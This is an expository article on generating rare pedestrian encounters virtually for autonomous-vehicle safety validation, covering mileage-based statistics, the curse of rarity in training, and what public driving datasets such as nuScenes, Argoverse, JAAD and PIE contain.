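# Virtual environments as a source of rare pedestrian encounters for autonomous-vehicle safety validation

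## Rare pedestrian encounters and how driverless cars are tested

An autonomous vehicle (AV) drives itself in the conditions its makers designed it for. Safety validation means gathering evidence that such a vehicle is safe enough for its intended use. Much of that evidence comes from driving on roads. But some of the pedestrian behaviour that matters most, such as a child running out or an adult stopping in mid-road, rarely happens in front of a test car, and nobody can safely stage it. Researchers and companies therefore create these encounters virtually, using people in virtual-reality headsets, simulated pedestrians, or AI models that generate entire street scenes.

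Suppose an AV is driving along a residential street lined with parked cars. A pedestrian steps out between two of them, sees the AV, hesitates with one foot in the lane and turns back. The encounter lasts a few seconds and nobody is hurt. Real pedestrians behave like this. *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* (Wang, Ebel and colleagues, 2026) lists ten crossing behaviours from earlier empirical studies, including pausing to assess the traffic, abandoning a crossing just after starting it, and running forward or stepping back when danger appears.

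AV software traditionally divides driving into perception, prediction and planning, according to *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a paper on a public dataset from Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities. Perception is difficult here because the sensors may pick up only the top of a head while the parked cars hide the pedestrian. When the whole person appears a few metres ahead, the software has to estimate their position, speed and direction from very few measurements. Trajectory prediction then forecasts where nearby people and vehicles will move in the next few seconds, including whether this pedestrian may keep walking, freeze or retreat. Finally, planning picks a path and a speed for the car.

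An AV that predicts the pedestrian will keep walking will brake hard, perhaps unnecessarily, while one that predicts a retreat will keep moving towards someone who may still change their mind. People often take a low approach speed as a sign that a vehicle is giving way, according to the studies that Wang and colleagues review, so the AV's braking can also prompt the pedestrian to step out again.

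*Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (Waymo, 2025) describes Waymo's current system. One component combines data from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light). Another forecasts what other road users will do and generates a path for the car, and a separate layer checks that path. Some researchers now prefer "end-to-end" designs, in which a single model turns sensor data into driving actions without distinct steps. Such a model still has to allow for what a pedestrian might do next.

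A driving log is the recorded sensor data and movements from real driving. Each excerpt in the dataset of Xu and colleagues lasts 20 seconds and contains video from eight cameras, a coarse route instruction (left, right or straight on) and the car's own path, speed and acceleration. An engineer can work out from such a record roughly where the pedestrian stood and when the turn back began, but not what the pedestrian would have done if the AV had braked half a second earlier. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) compares replaying a log to stepping into a video, because the traffic moves but does not react to anything the AV does differently. Engineers call this open-loop simulation. In a closed-loop simulation, the other road users react to the AV.

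Elayan and Kontar (2025), in *Consensus-Aware AV Behavior*, looked for pedestrian hesitation in tracks recorded by overhead cameras at four signal-controlled intersections in Washington, DC. They defined hesitation as moving faster than half a metre per second, slowing for several frames and then speeding up again, all with a left-turning vehicle within 15 metres. They found 23 cases, nine of them with AVs. In several, the pedestrian began slowing just as the AV entered the intersection, and Elayan and Kontar suggest that a car which did not visibly slow down may have looked as if it would not yield. This is a reasonable guess about the pedestrians' motives, but the tracks contain only positions and speeds, so they cannot confirm it.

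### Three meanings of "rare"

A scenario is a traffic situation defined by its road, its road users and their actions over time. An edge case is a rare or unexpected situation that the vehicle may handle badly. The long tail consists of the many kinds of situation that are each rare but together account for much of the remaining risk.

There is no agreed threshold for "rare". *Edge Case Detection in Automated Driving* (Rahmani, Rieder et al., 2024) follows earlier work in defining it relative to the size of the fleet, so a situation counts as an edge case if it will occur often enough in full-scale deployment to be a problem. A private motorist could ignore something that happens once in a million miles, but Waymo's cars cover millions of miles a week, and the company writes of navigating "one in a million" events weekly. The paper also counts novel situations, so electric scooters were an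 edge case when they first appeared, even if they quickly became common. Some authors reserve the term "corner case" for ordinary conditions that combine into something unusual, which would arguably include the pedestrian between the parked cars, but most of the literature uses the two terms interchangeably.

Xu and colleagues give a sense of how rare difficult driving situations are. They ran an automatic filter over 6,391,012 miles of driving logs to find many kinds of difficult situation, including pedestrian encounters, construction zones and debris on the road. It kept 6,888 miles, about 0.1 per cent. Human reviewers then discarded some 70 per cent of what remained, leaving about one mile in 3,000. This figure depends on the filter, which selected for difficulty as well as rarity.

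Writers on the subject often run those two properties together with a further one, absence from the data. All three come apart.

Exposure is how often a scenario occurs in real driving, per mile or per encounter. Whether the scenario appears in a dataset also depends on where and when the recording cars drove and what the curators kept. *Evaluating a VR System for Collecting Safety-Critical Vehicle-Pedestrian Interactions* (Weng, Mukoya and colleagues, 2023) describes jaywalking, for example, as sparsely observed both in real life and in real datasets. Yet when the researchers needed real jaywalkers for comparison, they flew a drone over a street near their university and filmed seven in an hour. They chose the street because jaywalkers use it, so the count doesn't indicate how common jaywalking is on streets in general. It does show that a behaviour can be common in one place and still be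 scarce in training datasets.

*A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (2025) defines a corner case solely as a possible driving scenario that is missing from the training data collected so far. As the paper notes, a case therefore stops being a corner case once someone adds it to the data. This definition is useful for building a training set but odd for judging safety, since adding a recording of a child running out does not change how often children run out, or whether the car can stop in time.

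Difficulty is a separate property that depends on the particular vehicle's sensors, brakes and software. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) points out that a rare case need not be difficult, even if it never came up during development, while some cases are inherently hard, such as detecting a heavily obscured pedestrian with only one type of sensor. Waymo has generated a computer simulation of a pedestrian dressed as a Tyrannosaurus rex. Such an encounter is very rare but may be quite easy to handle, because the figure is large and giving it plenty of room is a safe response. Pedestrians stepping out from behind parked cars are common and much harder to handle.

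Danger is separate from all of these properties. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021), a literature review, defines a critical scenario by its potential for harm, not by how often it occurs. A full account of risk has to combine frequency, difficulty and harm.

### What virtual encounters are for

Developers use virtual encounters to train a model, find faults in a vehicle, and estimate how safe the vehicle is. An encounter good enough for one purpose may be useless for another.

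In training, the virtual encounters are examples to learn from. In *JaywalkerVR*, for instance, Mukoya, Weng and colleagues (2024) recorded volunteers crossing virtual roads and used the recordings to further train a trajectory-prediction model. The movements must be lifelike enough for what the model learns to apply on real streets. Their frequency need not match reality, and developers often want more rare cases than real driving would supply. However, a model trained on too many examples of people darting into the road may predict that everybody on the pavement will do so.

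Fault-finding, technically called falsification, tests only whether the vehicle can fail. Stanford AI Lab's *Black Box Safety Validation* describes it as a contest in which an adversary varies the disturbances in the environment, such as a pedestrian's movements, until it finds a sequence that makes the system fail. The pedestrian who turns back does not have to be typical, and nobody needs to know how common such people are. If the software loses track of anyone who steps backwards, one believable example is enough to send an engineer looking for the bug. The example does have to be believable, because a simulated pedestrian who sprints into the side of a passing car will produce a collision with any vehicle, whether or not it has a defect.

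Estimating safety is much more demanding than finding a failure. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) distinguishes between finding a failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure, which it calls important for acceptance and certification. The last two tasks require a model of how likely each disturbance is. Engineers cannot get the probability of failure by counting the failures a search finds. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) notes that falsification methods tend to converge on a single failure, such as the most likely or the most severe, and leave the rest unexplored.

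The usual remedy is importance sampling, in which rare events are simulated more often than they occur and the results are weighted back to their real frequency. The weight is the real frequency divided by the simulated one. If one pedestrian in 10,000 turns back in mid-crossing and a simulator raises that to one in ten, each collision in a turn-back encounter counts as a thousandth of a collision. If 100,000 simulated encounters include 10,000 turn-backs and 50 of those end in a collision, the weighted total is 0.05 collisions in 100,000 encounters, or one in two million. But if the real frequency of turning back is one in 1,000, the same simulation results imply one collision in 200,000 encounters, a rate ten times higher. The estimate also depends on virtual pedestrians turning back at the same speed and distance as real ones.

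Generating more simulated encounters does not supply pedestrian behavior that is missing from the recorded ones. *Modeling Vehicle-Type-Specific Pedestrian Crash Avoidance Behavior in Safety-Critical Interactions* (2026) found 411 interactions between pedestrians and AVs in Argoverse 2, a public driving dataset. The study trained simulated pedestrians on these interactions and generated 29,934 safety-critical sequences for analysis, about 73 for each recorded interaction. The larger set has no independent source of information about how people behave near an AV.

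Waymo uses its own simulator for both training and testing. This is efficient, but a vehicle trained with one kind of simulated pedestrian may perform well with that kind in a test and worse with real pedestrians.

In June 2026 a UN forum approved the first global rules for fully autonomous driving systems. Manufacturers will have to demonstrate safety through simulation, track tests and real-world trials, and their virtual tools must meet strict credibility criteria, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Each country still has to bring the rules into its own law. A country that finds it cannot do so gives written notice of the reason, according to *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator.

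### The argument for going virtual

The case for virtual encounters is short:

1. Some rare pedestrian encounters are dangerous.
2. Driving logs hold few of them.
3. Staging them with real people and real cars is unsafe or unethical.
4. So developers should produce them virtually.

The first step is hard to dispute. The second rests partly on a calculation of how many miles a fleet must drive to encounter a rare event, and partly on what the datasets contain. For example, *Generating Realistic Safety-Critical Scenarios for Vehicle-Pedestrian Interactions* (2026) lists sparse safety-critical interactions as the limitation of a large public Waymo dataset.

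For the third step, Weng and colleagues point to children, who take more risks than adults when crossing and seem less predictable, and whom child-protection laws keep out of dangerous experiments. In many places, asking adults to jaywalk means asking them to break the law. A dummy on a test track avoids both problems, but it can't react to the car as a pedestrian would. *Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving in Road Construction Zones* (October 2026) still applied the same reasoning when it recommended immersive simulation for interactions that are difficult or unsafe to reproduce in traffic.

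The conclusion also depends on virtual behaviour resembling real behaviour. The behavioural gap is the difference between how a person acts in a simulation and how they act in the same situation on a real street. The reasons to doubt this resemblance differ between virtual methods.

Immersive virtual reality (VR) is a computer-generated scene that a person sees through a headset or on surrounding screens and that responds to their movements. It is a form of human-in-the-loop simulation, in which a real person controls at least one road user in real time. Someone who knows that the virtual car cannot hurt them may cross where they would otherwise have waited.

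Simulated pedestrians remove the need for volunteers. Programmers write rules for them or train them by trial and error, and judge them partly by gap acceptance, the decision to cross in the time between two vehicles. Wang and colleagues warn that pedestrians who follow a fixed script may make a vehicle look safer than it is, since they never hesitate or retreat. Pedestrians in their own model can do both, but the model covers only marked crosswalks, not crossings between parked cars.

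A world model is an AI model that generates how a scene will look and change, and driverless-car developers use it as a simulator. Waymo (2026) built one that can produce situations its fleet has never observed, such as tornadoes or a stray elephant. A generated street can look convincing even when no one has checked whether the people in it move like real pedestrians.

Some of the AV specialists whom Weng and colleagues interviewed expected VR data to differ from real-world data, as other simulated data does. Weng and colleagues respond in part that edge cases sometimes feel unreal because they are unexpected, so odd behaviour in a headset is not necessarily less genuine. This response has some merit, but it could be given for almost any strange result, which makes it hard to test whether people behave in VR as they would on a real street. A volunteer who steps out, hesitates and turns back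 may be reacting as a startled person would on any street, or the headset may have cut off the volunteer's side vision, so that the car seemed to come from nowhere. The recorded path could look identical in both cases, and only evidence from outside the simulation can settle which occurred.

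## Why road miles alone reveal too few rare events

The most direct evidence from outside a simulation comes from driving on real roads and counting what goes wrong. Measuring the worst outcomes this way takes an extremely long time. In *Driving to Safety*, a report from the US research institute RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how long and concluded that developers "cannot simply drive their way to safety".

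### What a clean record shows

Suppose an AV has driven n miles without a fatal crash. If its true rate is r fatal crashes per mile, the chance of driving one mile without one is 1 − r, and the chance of driving all n miles without one is (1 − r)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−rn) when r is small. A higher rate makes a clean record less likely. By convention, statisticians rule out any rate that would produce a clean record less than 5 per cent of the time. Setting e^(−rn) equal to 0.05 gives rn ≈ 3, so the upper limit on the rate is about 3/n.

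After a million miles without a death, the upper limit on the death rate is three per million miles, about 275 times the rate for American drivers. Kalra and Paddock used the 2013 US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Lowering the limit to that rate would take 275 million miles without a death (3 divided by the rate), or 12.5 years for a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. The US rate rose to 1.38 in 2021 and fell to an estimated 1.10 in 2025, according to NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026), so the required mileage is almost the same today.

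The resulting "95 per cent confidence" means that a car worse than human drivers would have had at most a 5 per cent chance of such a record. It does not mean that there is a 95 per cent chance that the car is at least as safe as a human driver. The calculation also assumes that the car and its surroundings stay the same throughout. Lorenzo Strigini, a reliability researcher at City St George's, University of London, accepts that this assumption is normally false. He still defends the calculation, in a mailing-list exchange reproduced by Jones (2025) in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, because it exposes overoptimistic claims even under the best possible conditions.

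A driving record with no deaths gives only an upper limit on the fatality rate, and estimating the rate itself requires some deaths to count. Counts of rare, independent events typically vary by about their square root, so a count of 100 varies by about 10. A 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 times that variation on either side. To estimate the rate to within 20 per cent, 1.96/√x must equal 0.2, where x is the number of deaths, so x is about 96. At 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, 96 deaths would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the 100-car fleet. A safety test that required 96 deaths would also be unacceptable however long it took.

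Comparisons with human drivers are harder still when the difference is small. Kalra and Paddock calculate that an AV with a true death rate 20 per cent below the human one would have to drive 11 billion miles to have an 80 per cent chance of demonstrating the improvement. For a 5 per cent improvement, they calculate 215 billion miles.

### The same calculation for pedestrians

Those figures cover all road deaths, and pedestrian deaths are rarer. NHTSA's *Pedestrians* (2026) reports 7,080 pedestrian deaths in 2024, the latest year with a full official count. Americans drove about 3,294 billion miles that year. That is 2.15 pedestrian deaths per billion miles, or one every 465 million miles. The table applies Kalra and Paddock's formulas to NHTSA's counts.

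| Event | US miles driven per event | Clean miles needed to match the US rate | Miles needed to estimate the rate within 20 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any road death (2013) | 92 million | 275 million | 8.8 billion |
| Pedestrian injury (2024) | 46 million | 138 million | 4.4 billion |
| Pedestrian death (2024) | 465 million | 1.4 billion | 45 billion |
| Death of a pedestrian aged 14 or under (2024) | 19 billion | 57 billion | 1.8 trillion |

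The last row applies to cases such as a child running out between parked cars. NHTSA counts 172 child pedestrian deaths in 2024. Measuring an AV's rate of such deaths to within 20 per cent would take more than half as many miles as Americans drive in a year.

The test requires more miles as roads get safer. Jackson, Raymond and Macek (2026), in *Pedestrian Traffic Fatalities by State*, a report for the association of state highway safety offices, project 6,732 pedestrian deaths in 2025, or 2.03 per billion miles. At that rate, the test requires almost 1.5 billion clean miles rather than 1.4 billion. State counts are about 2 per cent higher than federal ones, partly because some states include deaths in car parks and deaths more than 30 days after the crash. NHTSA's definition of a pedestrian excludes people in wheelchairs and on skateboards or scooters, so the official rate omits some of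 the road users who may be hardest for an AV to interpret.

### Why the national rate misleads in a city

A national rate of pedestrian deaths per mile is a poor benchmark for a robotaxi fleet, because robotaxis spend most of their time on streets where people walk. The national rate includes a very large number of miles on motorways and country roads with few pedestrians, whereas 84 per cent of US pedestrian deaths happen in urban areas.

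Waymo's safety data indicate the size of the distortion. The company estimates that human drivers covering the same 271.3 million miles on the same city streets would have had about 93 crashes that injured a pedestrian, or 34 per 100 million miles. The national figure is roughly 2.2 injured pedestrians per 100 million miles. Part of the gap exists because Waymo adjusts its estimate for crashes not reported to the police, but without that adjustment the local rate would still be about ten times the national one. A fleet that injured pedestrians at the same rate as local human drivers would therefore look about ten times as dangerous as the average American driver.

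Crash rates also differ between cities. Waymo puts human drivers' rate of crashes with serious or fatal injuries at 0.10 per million miles in Phoenix and 0.39 in San Francisco. It advises against using a national average, and weights its benchmarks by how much its cars drive in each part of a city. It cannot make the same adjustment for the time of day, because the public mileage figures are annual averages. This is a serious gap for pedestrians, since 76 per cent of pedestrian deaths occur in the dark. Ideally the benchmark would be based on encounters with pedestrians instead of miles, but as Jackson and colleagues point out, the US has no good national data even on how far people walk.

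The test is shorter where the local rate of pedestrian deaths is higher. If a city had three times the national rate per mile, a fleet could show that it matches the city's rate by driving about 470 million miles without a pedestrian death, instead of 1.4 billion. The figures in the table are best read as orders of magnitude.

### The curse of rarity

Rarity also makes it harder for a car to learn. In *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, a comment in *Nature Communications*, Liu and Feng (2024) argue that dangerous situations are expensive to observe and give a learning system very little signal when they are observed.

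At each step in training a neural network, software calculates how each example in a batch would change the network's parameters, then applies the average change. Suppose one example in a million is safety-critical, such as a pedestrian who turns back in mid-road, and each batch holds 1,000 examples. Then about 999 batches in 1,000 contain no such pedestrian. The ordinary examples still change the parameters, but those changes are noise for handling the dangerous case. When a batch does include the pedestrian, that example makes up only a thousandth of the average.

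Liu and Feng state this as a theorem. They compare the ordinary average with one that sets every non-critical example to zero. Both point in the same direction on average, but if critical examples make up a share p of the data, the variance of the ordinary average is at least 1/p times as large. If one example in a million is critical, the variance is at least a million times as large. Liu and Feng call this growth exponential, but only because they measure rarity on a logarithmic scale. Each tenfold drop in frequency multiplies the variance by at least ten.

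The theorem assumes that ordinary examples contribute nothing on average and that a critical example changes the parameters about as much as an ordinary one does. The second assumption seems doubtful once a network has mastered ordinary driving, because its biggest errors, and therefore its biggest corrections, will then tend to come from unfamiliar cases. Liu and Feng defend it mainly for the beginning of training. The curse may therefore be milder later on, though it hardly goes away. They note that existing methods for rebalancing data cope with ratios of up to about 1,000 to one, while driving data often exceed a million to one. Dangerous events also become rarer as a car improves, which leaves it fewer to learn from.

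The earlier version of the paper, *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022), warns that training on a collection of crashes alone would not be enough. The network also needs near misses, so that it can learn what separates them from crashes. It may learn nothing from the opening seconds of a crash recording, before anything has gone wrong. This is a good argument for virtual encounters, where the same pedestrian can step out twice, with the car braking in time once and too late the other time. Liu and Feng note, however, that inaccurate simulations can make a car look either safer or more dangerous than it is.

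### Whether the surprises run out

One approach to autonomous-vehicle safety is to drive until something surprising happens, fix the problem and drive on. Philip Koopman, an AV-safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that whether this ever makes the car safe enough depends on how the surprises are distributed.

Suppose a car meets one surprise per million miles. If there are only ten kinds of surprise, each occurring once in 10 million miles, the engineers will probably have seen and fixed all ten after 50 million miles. If there are instead 100,000 kinds, each occurring once in 100 billion miles, the car meets surprises at the same initial rate, but after 50 million miles the engineers will have fixed only about 50 kinds. The other 99,950 remain, so new surprises arrive at practically the same rate as before. This long tail is "heavy" because it hardly shrinks as the engineers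 work through it.

Liu and Feng write that the shape of the distribution is not essential to the problem. This seems right for learning, because an event that happens once in 10 million miles is hard to learn from no matter what other events occur. But the shape matters a great deal to a company deciding whether another year of driving and fixing faults will help.

The weak point in the heavy-tail argument is that it depends on what counts as one kind of surprise. Training a car to recognise a pedestrian in a dinosaur costume fixes one kind, but training it to keep clear of any large moving object it cannot identify may fix thousands. The argument is therefore stronger against narrow patches than against systems that generalise well. It also applies to virtual testing, since a library of simulated pedestrians helps little with rare events if each one leads only to a patch for that case.

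### Replies to the mileage argument

Counting less severe events is the simplest way to get evidence sooner, as Kalra and Paddock note. They put reported injuries at 77 per 100 million miles for human drivers. By their estimate, an autonomous fleet would need only 3.9 million miles without such an injury to show that it matches that rate, 125 million to measure its own rate within 20 per cent, and 161 million to show a 20 per cent improvement. Waymo's 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026 exceed all of these. Large differences also take fewer miles to detect than small ones, and Waymo reports seven crashes with pedestrian injuries, compared with the 93 expected from its human benchmark.

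Pedestrian deaths may not have fallen by a similar proportion to injuries, because the ratio of deaths to injuries varies even among human drivers. NHTSA's figures work out to seven pedestrian deaths for every 100 pedestrians injured in 2016, 12 in 2021 and 10 in 2024. The ratio for AVs could be lower if they brake early enough that many otherwise fatal collisions only cause injuries, or higher if they avoid the easy collisions but not the worst ones.

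Another reply is that nobody judges a car by its mileage alone. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) uses Bayesian statistics, which start from a prior degree of belief and update it as evidence comes in. By the time a car reaches the road, its engineers have checked the design, verified the backup safety systems and run simulations, all of which can support some confidence in advance.

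Their method starts with the assessor's probability that the car already meets an engineering goal, in their example a death rate 100 times lower than that of human drivers, and otherwise makes the most pessimistic assumptions the assessor's beliefs allow. If nobody has died, the worst case is a car that either only just meets the goal or is very slightly worse than human drivers. An assessor who begins 90 per cent confident has odds of 9 to 1. Reaching 95 per cent means odds of 19 to 1, so the miles driven without a death have to multiply the odds by 2.1, which takes 69 million miles. An assessor who begins only 10 per cent confident needs to multiply the odds by 171, which takes 476 million miles, far more than Kalra and Paddock's 275 million.

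Most of the reduction in required driving comes from the prior belief. Someone who was 95 per cent confident at the outset would not need to drive at all. The argument therefore depends on whether the initial confidence was justified. Zhao and colleagues count simulation among the possible grounds for it, so unrealistic virtual pedestrians could undermine even an argument that appears to rest on road miles.

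A single death also greatly increases the number of miles this method requires. To show a rate of 0.41 deaths per 100 million miles, the assessor with 90 per cent confidence needs about 186 million miles if there have been no deaths, but 3.9 billion if there has been one. This is because, after a death, the most pessimistic reading of the assessor's belief is that the car is either almost perfect or not good enough, and an almost perfect car would hardly ever kill anyone.

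Moving to a new city or installing new software also weakens the evidence. Suppose a car has reached 95 per cent confidence with 69 million clean miles in one city. If the assessor is 99 per cent sure that a second city is no more dangerous, the car needs another 19 million clean miles there; if the assessor is only 80 per cent sure, it needs 170 million. The same figures apply to a software update.

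The last reply is that fleets have grown. When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google had 55 test cars, which had driven 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode between 2009 and 2015. Jones calls the 400-year figure "just silly", since 100,000 cars driving an hour a day, 250 days a year, would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. Waymo's fleet is smaller than that but far larger than the 100 cars Kalra and Paddock imagined. Waymo (2026) had analysed just over 220 million miles through March and added about 50 million in the following three months. The imagined 100-car fleet would need more than two years to drive those 50 million miles.

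In 2016, Kalra and Paddock thought that only crash rates could realistically be compared by driving, and that even this might take years. Waymo now has enough miles to compare injury rates too, including those for pedestrians, so the 2016 argument is out of date for crashes and injuries.

The argument largely holds for deaths. Waymo's total is just short of 275 million miles, and that threshold applies only to a fleet with no deaths. The company says it has not yet driven enough miles for a statistically significant result on fatal crashes, and it reports them together with serious injuries. The evidence on pedestrian deaths is even more limited. At the national rate, 271.3 million miles of human driving would produce about 0.6 pedestrian deaths, so a fleet no safer than average would have a better than even chance of causing none. At its present pace of roughly 200 million miles a year,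 Waymo would pass 1.4 billion miles in five or six years but would need more than two centuries to reach 45 billion. Both times would be shorter if its annual mileage increased.

Kalra and Paddock also asked whether a company could prove its cars safe before releasing them. Waymo's 271.3 million miles were all driven without a human driver, so its cars were already on public streets while it gathered the evidence. The miles also span many software releases, which Waymo pools because each release has too few miles on its own. A company about to launch its first driverless car has no such record.

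## What driving logs and public datasets contain

People who argue for virtual encounters assume that driving logs contain few dangerous encounters with pedestrians. Outside researchers can rarely check this against a company's own logs, so they work with public datasets. Companies and universities select the scenes in these datasets from much longer recordings, and their selection heavily affects what researchers find.

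### How curators chose the scenes

*nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019) describes a dataset that two cars recorded in Boston and Singapore. The team took 15 hours of driving from a larger collection and picked out 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds by hand, looking for jaywalkers among other things. Annotators labelled the objects in view twice a second. Each labelled moment shows seven pedestrians on average, which gives roughly 280,000 pedestrian labels, though a person who stays in view for ten seconds accounts for about 20 of them. The labels distinguish children from adults, but the official tests merge children, adults, construction workers and police officers into one class, so a model can get a top score without being able to tell a child from an adult. The tests also leave out wheelchairs and pushchairs.

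Pedestrians mattered even less in the first Argoverse dataset, which tests trajectory prediction. *Argoverse* (2019) describes searching 1,006 hours of driving in Miami and Pittsburgh for vehicles doing something interesting, and finding them in 320 of those hours. Models had to forecast the path of one vehicle per scene. *Argoverse 2* (Wilson, Qi and colleagues, 2023) added pedestrians and cyclists as targets. Its motion dataset has 250,000 scenes from six US cities. A model receives the first five seconds of each scene and forecasts the remaining six. In one test, 677 of 9,955 targets were pedestrians, about 7 per cent.

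A target has to stay in the sensors' view for all 11 seconds of the clip, so someone who steps out from between parked cars partway through cannot be one, although their track may still appear in the background. A simple forecasting method missed the targets' final positions by 1.3 metres for pedestrians and 5.9 metres for vehicles. Wilson and colleagues warn that the smaller error doesn't mean pedestrian forecasting is solved, because people move slowly and a small error about a person can matter more than a large one about a car. For example, an error of one metre can place a pedestrian on the kerb when they are in the lane.

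The Waymo Open Motion Dataset contains 574 hours of driving from six US cities. Ettinger, Cheng and colleagues (2021) report in *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving* that 57 per cent of its scenes include at least one pedestrian. Of the validation scenes that test interactions between two road users, 14.9 per cent pair a vehicle with a pedestrian. These interactions can be quite mild, as in the paper's example of a car waiting for somebody to finish crossing before it turns.

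Two datasets from York University in Toronto, JAAD and PIE, focus on pedestrians. JAAD consists of 346 short clips taken from more than 240 hours of footage, according to its official page, *Joint Attention in Autonomous Driving (JAAD) Dataset*. Its 82,032 frames last about 46 minutes, or 0.3 per cent of the recorded footage. *Joint Attention in Autonomous Driving (JAAD)* (2016) reports that most of the clips show daytime driving. PIE has more than six hours of continuous video, all from Toronto in clear weather, according to *TrajFusionNet* (2025). Both datasets are old, but *GLANCE-LT* (2026) reports that they are still the ones researchers mostly use to test predictions of whether a pedestrian will cross.

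Most of these collections contain a higher proportion of unusual behaviour than ordinary driving does because their makers sought it out, so they cannot be used to estimate how often it occurs. The number of jaywalkers in nuScenes, for example, depends on how many the curators chose to include.

### How much crossing JAAD and PIE contain

Riaz, Wielgosz and López Peña (2026) write in *ARCANE-PedSynth* that crossing events make up "fewer than 10% of observed frames" in real-world datasets such as JAAD and PIE. They give no count, and most of the published counts contradict this claim. The table combines totals from the official JAAD and PIE pages (the latter titled *Pedestrian Intention Estimation (PIE) Dataset*) with label counts that largely the same group published in *Synthetic Data Generation Framework, Dataset, and Efficient Deep Model* (Riaz, Wielgosz and colleagues, 2024). A label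 here means one pedestrian in one frame.

| Share that crosses | JAAD | PIE |
|---|---|---|
| Of all pedestrians | 495 of 2,786 (18%) | 519 of 1,842 (28%) |
| Of pedestrians with behaviour labels | 495 of 686 (72%) | 519 of 1,842 (28%) |
| Of crossing and non-crossing labels | 78,800 of 96,600 (82%) | 265,200 of 474,800 (56%) |
| Of all pedestrian boxes | 78,800 of 378,643 (21%) | 265,200 of 738,970 (36%) |

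The label counts may be too high, since "crossing" can include people who are about to cross. The counts of people do not have this problem, and *Assessing Cross-dataset Generalization of Pedestrian Crossing Predictors* (2022) gives similar ones, 490 of 2,580 for JAAD and 512 of 1,842 for PIE. Some crossings may also lack labels. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025), a survey of driving datasets, describes a scene in which two people are visibly crossing but only the non-crossing pedestrians are annotated.

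The 10 per cent may refer to video frames in which anybody is crossing. In JAAD, that would be about 8,200 frames, or four and a half minutes, for 495 crossings. That leaves roughly half a second per crossing, which is impossible unless most people crossed in large groups. In PIE, a tenth of all 909,480 frames is about 50 minutes, or nearly six seconds per crossing, so the claim may well be right. If only PIE's 293,437 annotated frames count, the claim is doubtful again, because each crossing would have less than two seconds.

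The exact percentage matters little for safety validation, since ordinary crossing is not the rare behaviour. Riaz and colleagues also write that jaywalking, sudden dashes and pauses in mid-road are severely underrepresented. This is much more plausible, though they give no count for it either. The official totals mostly separate people who cross from people who don't. PIE's page lists 894 people who intended to cross and did not, but volunteers judged these intentions from the video, and many of the 894 may simply have been waiting at a red light. Both datasets tag actions such as walking, standing and crossing frame by frame, so researchers could search the tags for people who stop in the road.

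### What four interviews add

Weng and colleagues interviewed four people who had worked with data on vehicles and pedestrians. Two were academics who study AV perception, prediction and planning. The other two were a test engineer at a large AV company and an academic who studies how mobile robots move among people.

One of the AV academics estimated that 75 to 80 per cent of the data they had worked with was "uneventful", with many empty roads and few lane changes. The academic saw many people crossing at intersections but few walking along the pavement, who might step into the road at any moment. The estimate is one person's impression, and it concerns driving in general more than pedestrians. Even so, a dataset that is one-fifth eventful would still be hundreds of times richer in events than Waymo's raw logs, of which Xu and colleagues kept about one mile in 3,000. They were probably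 stricter about what counted as an event.

Interviewees also complained that trajectory datasets reduce a pedestrian to a point or a box, which hides the turn of the head that might show whether the person has seen the car. The motion files in Argoverse 2, for example, contain tracks and maps but no images. The car's original recording captures body pose, but later processing removes it. The original camera images are available in nuScenes, and Riaz and colleagues used software to estimate pedestrians' skeletons from the JAAD and PIE videos.

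The test engineer said that their company's AV often mistakes traffic officers standing in the road for pedestrians crossing it. One account from someone in that job is enough to show that the error happens, but not how frequently it happens or whether other companies' cars make it too. A test that puts police officers and other pedestrians in the same class, as the nuScenes test does, could easily miss the problem.

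Four interviews are too few to show how common these opinions are in the field. Weng and colleagues found their interviewees through direct contacts and set out to confirm limitations they already suspected, as part of the case for a VR system. The interviews are mainly useful for identifying what to check in the data.

### How engineers search a log

Nobody can watch millions of miles of video, so engineers start with software that finds and tracks every object in the log. It is more accurate than the car was at the time because it can use both earlier and later frames. Engineers then write rules to search the tracks. Ettinger and colleagues describe a rule that finds two road users whose paths cross a given time apart. Adding a rule about hard braking would retrieve people who passed just in front of a car that had to stop suddenly.

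For pedestrians, Xu and colleagues looked for people crossing while partly hidden or in bad weather, unexpected behaviour that forced the car to avoid a collision, and unsafe manoeuvres "specific to the autonomous vehicle".

Every rule depends on someone's idea of what a rare event looks like. *PCICF* (Gu, Cabrero-Daniel and colleagues, 2025) converts pedestrians' movements into patterns resembling barcodes and compares them with a dictionary of 104 kinds of crossing. It defines a crossing as starting on one side of the road and ending on the other. Under this definition, a pedestrian who steps out, hesitates and turns back has not crossed, so the method could miss behaviour that a safety engineer wants to find.

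Argoverse 2 has a broader scoring system, which favours sharp turns, strong acceleration or braking, complicated junctions, crowds and paths that cross the AV's route. But a lone pedestrian who slows to a stop on a straight residential street would meet few of these criteria. One academic whom Weng and colleagues interviewed thought that scenes selected this way were still mostly uninteresting, and that no simple rule separates interesting scenes from boring ones.

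Rules that search tracks also fail when the tracking software has missed the person, because there is no track to find. Gu and colleagues cite an example from ISO 21448, an international safety standard for road vehicles, in which a detector might ignore a skateboarder who moves faster than the pedestrians in its training data.

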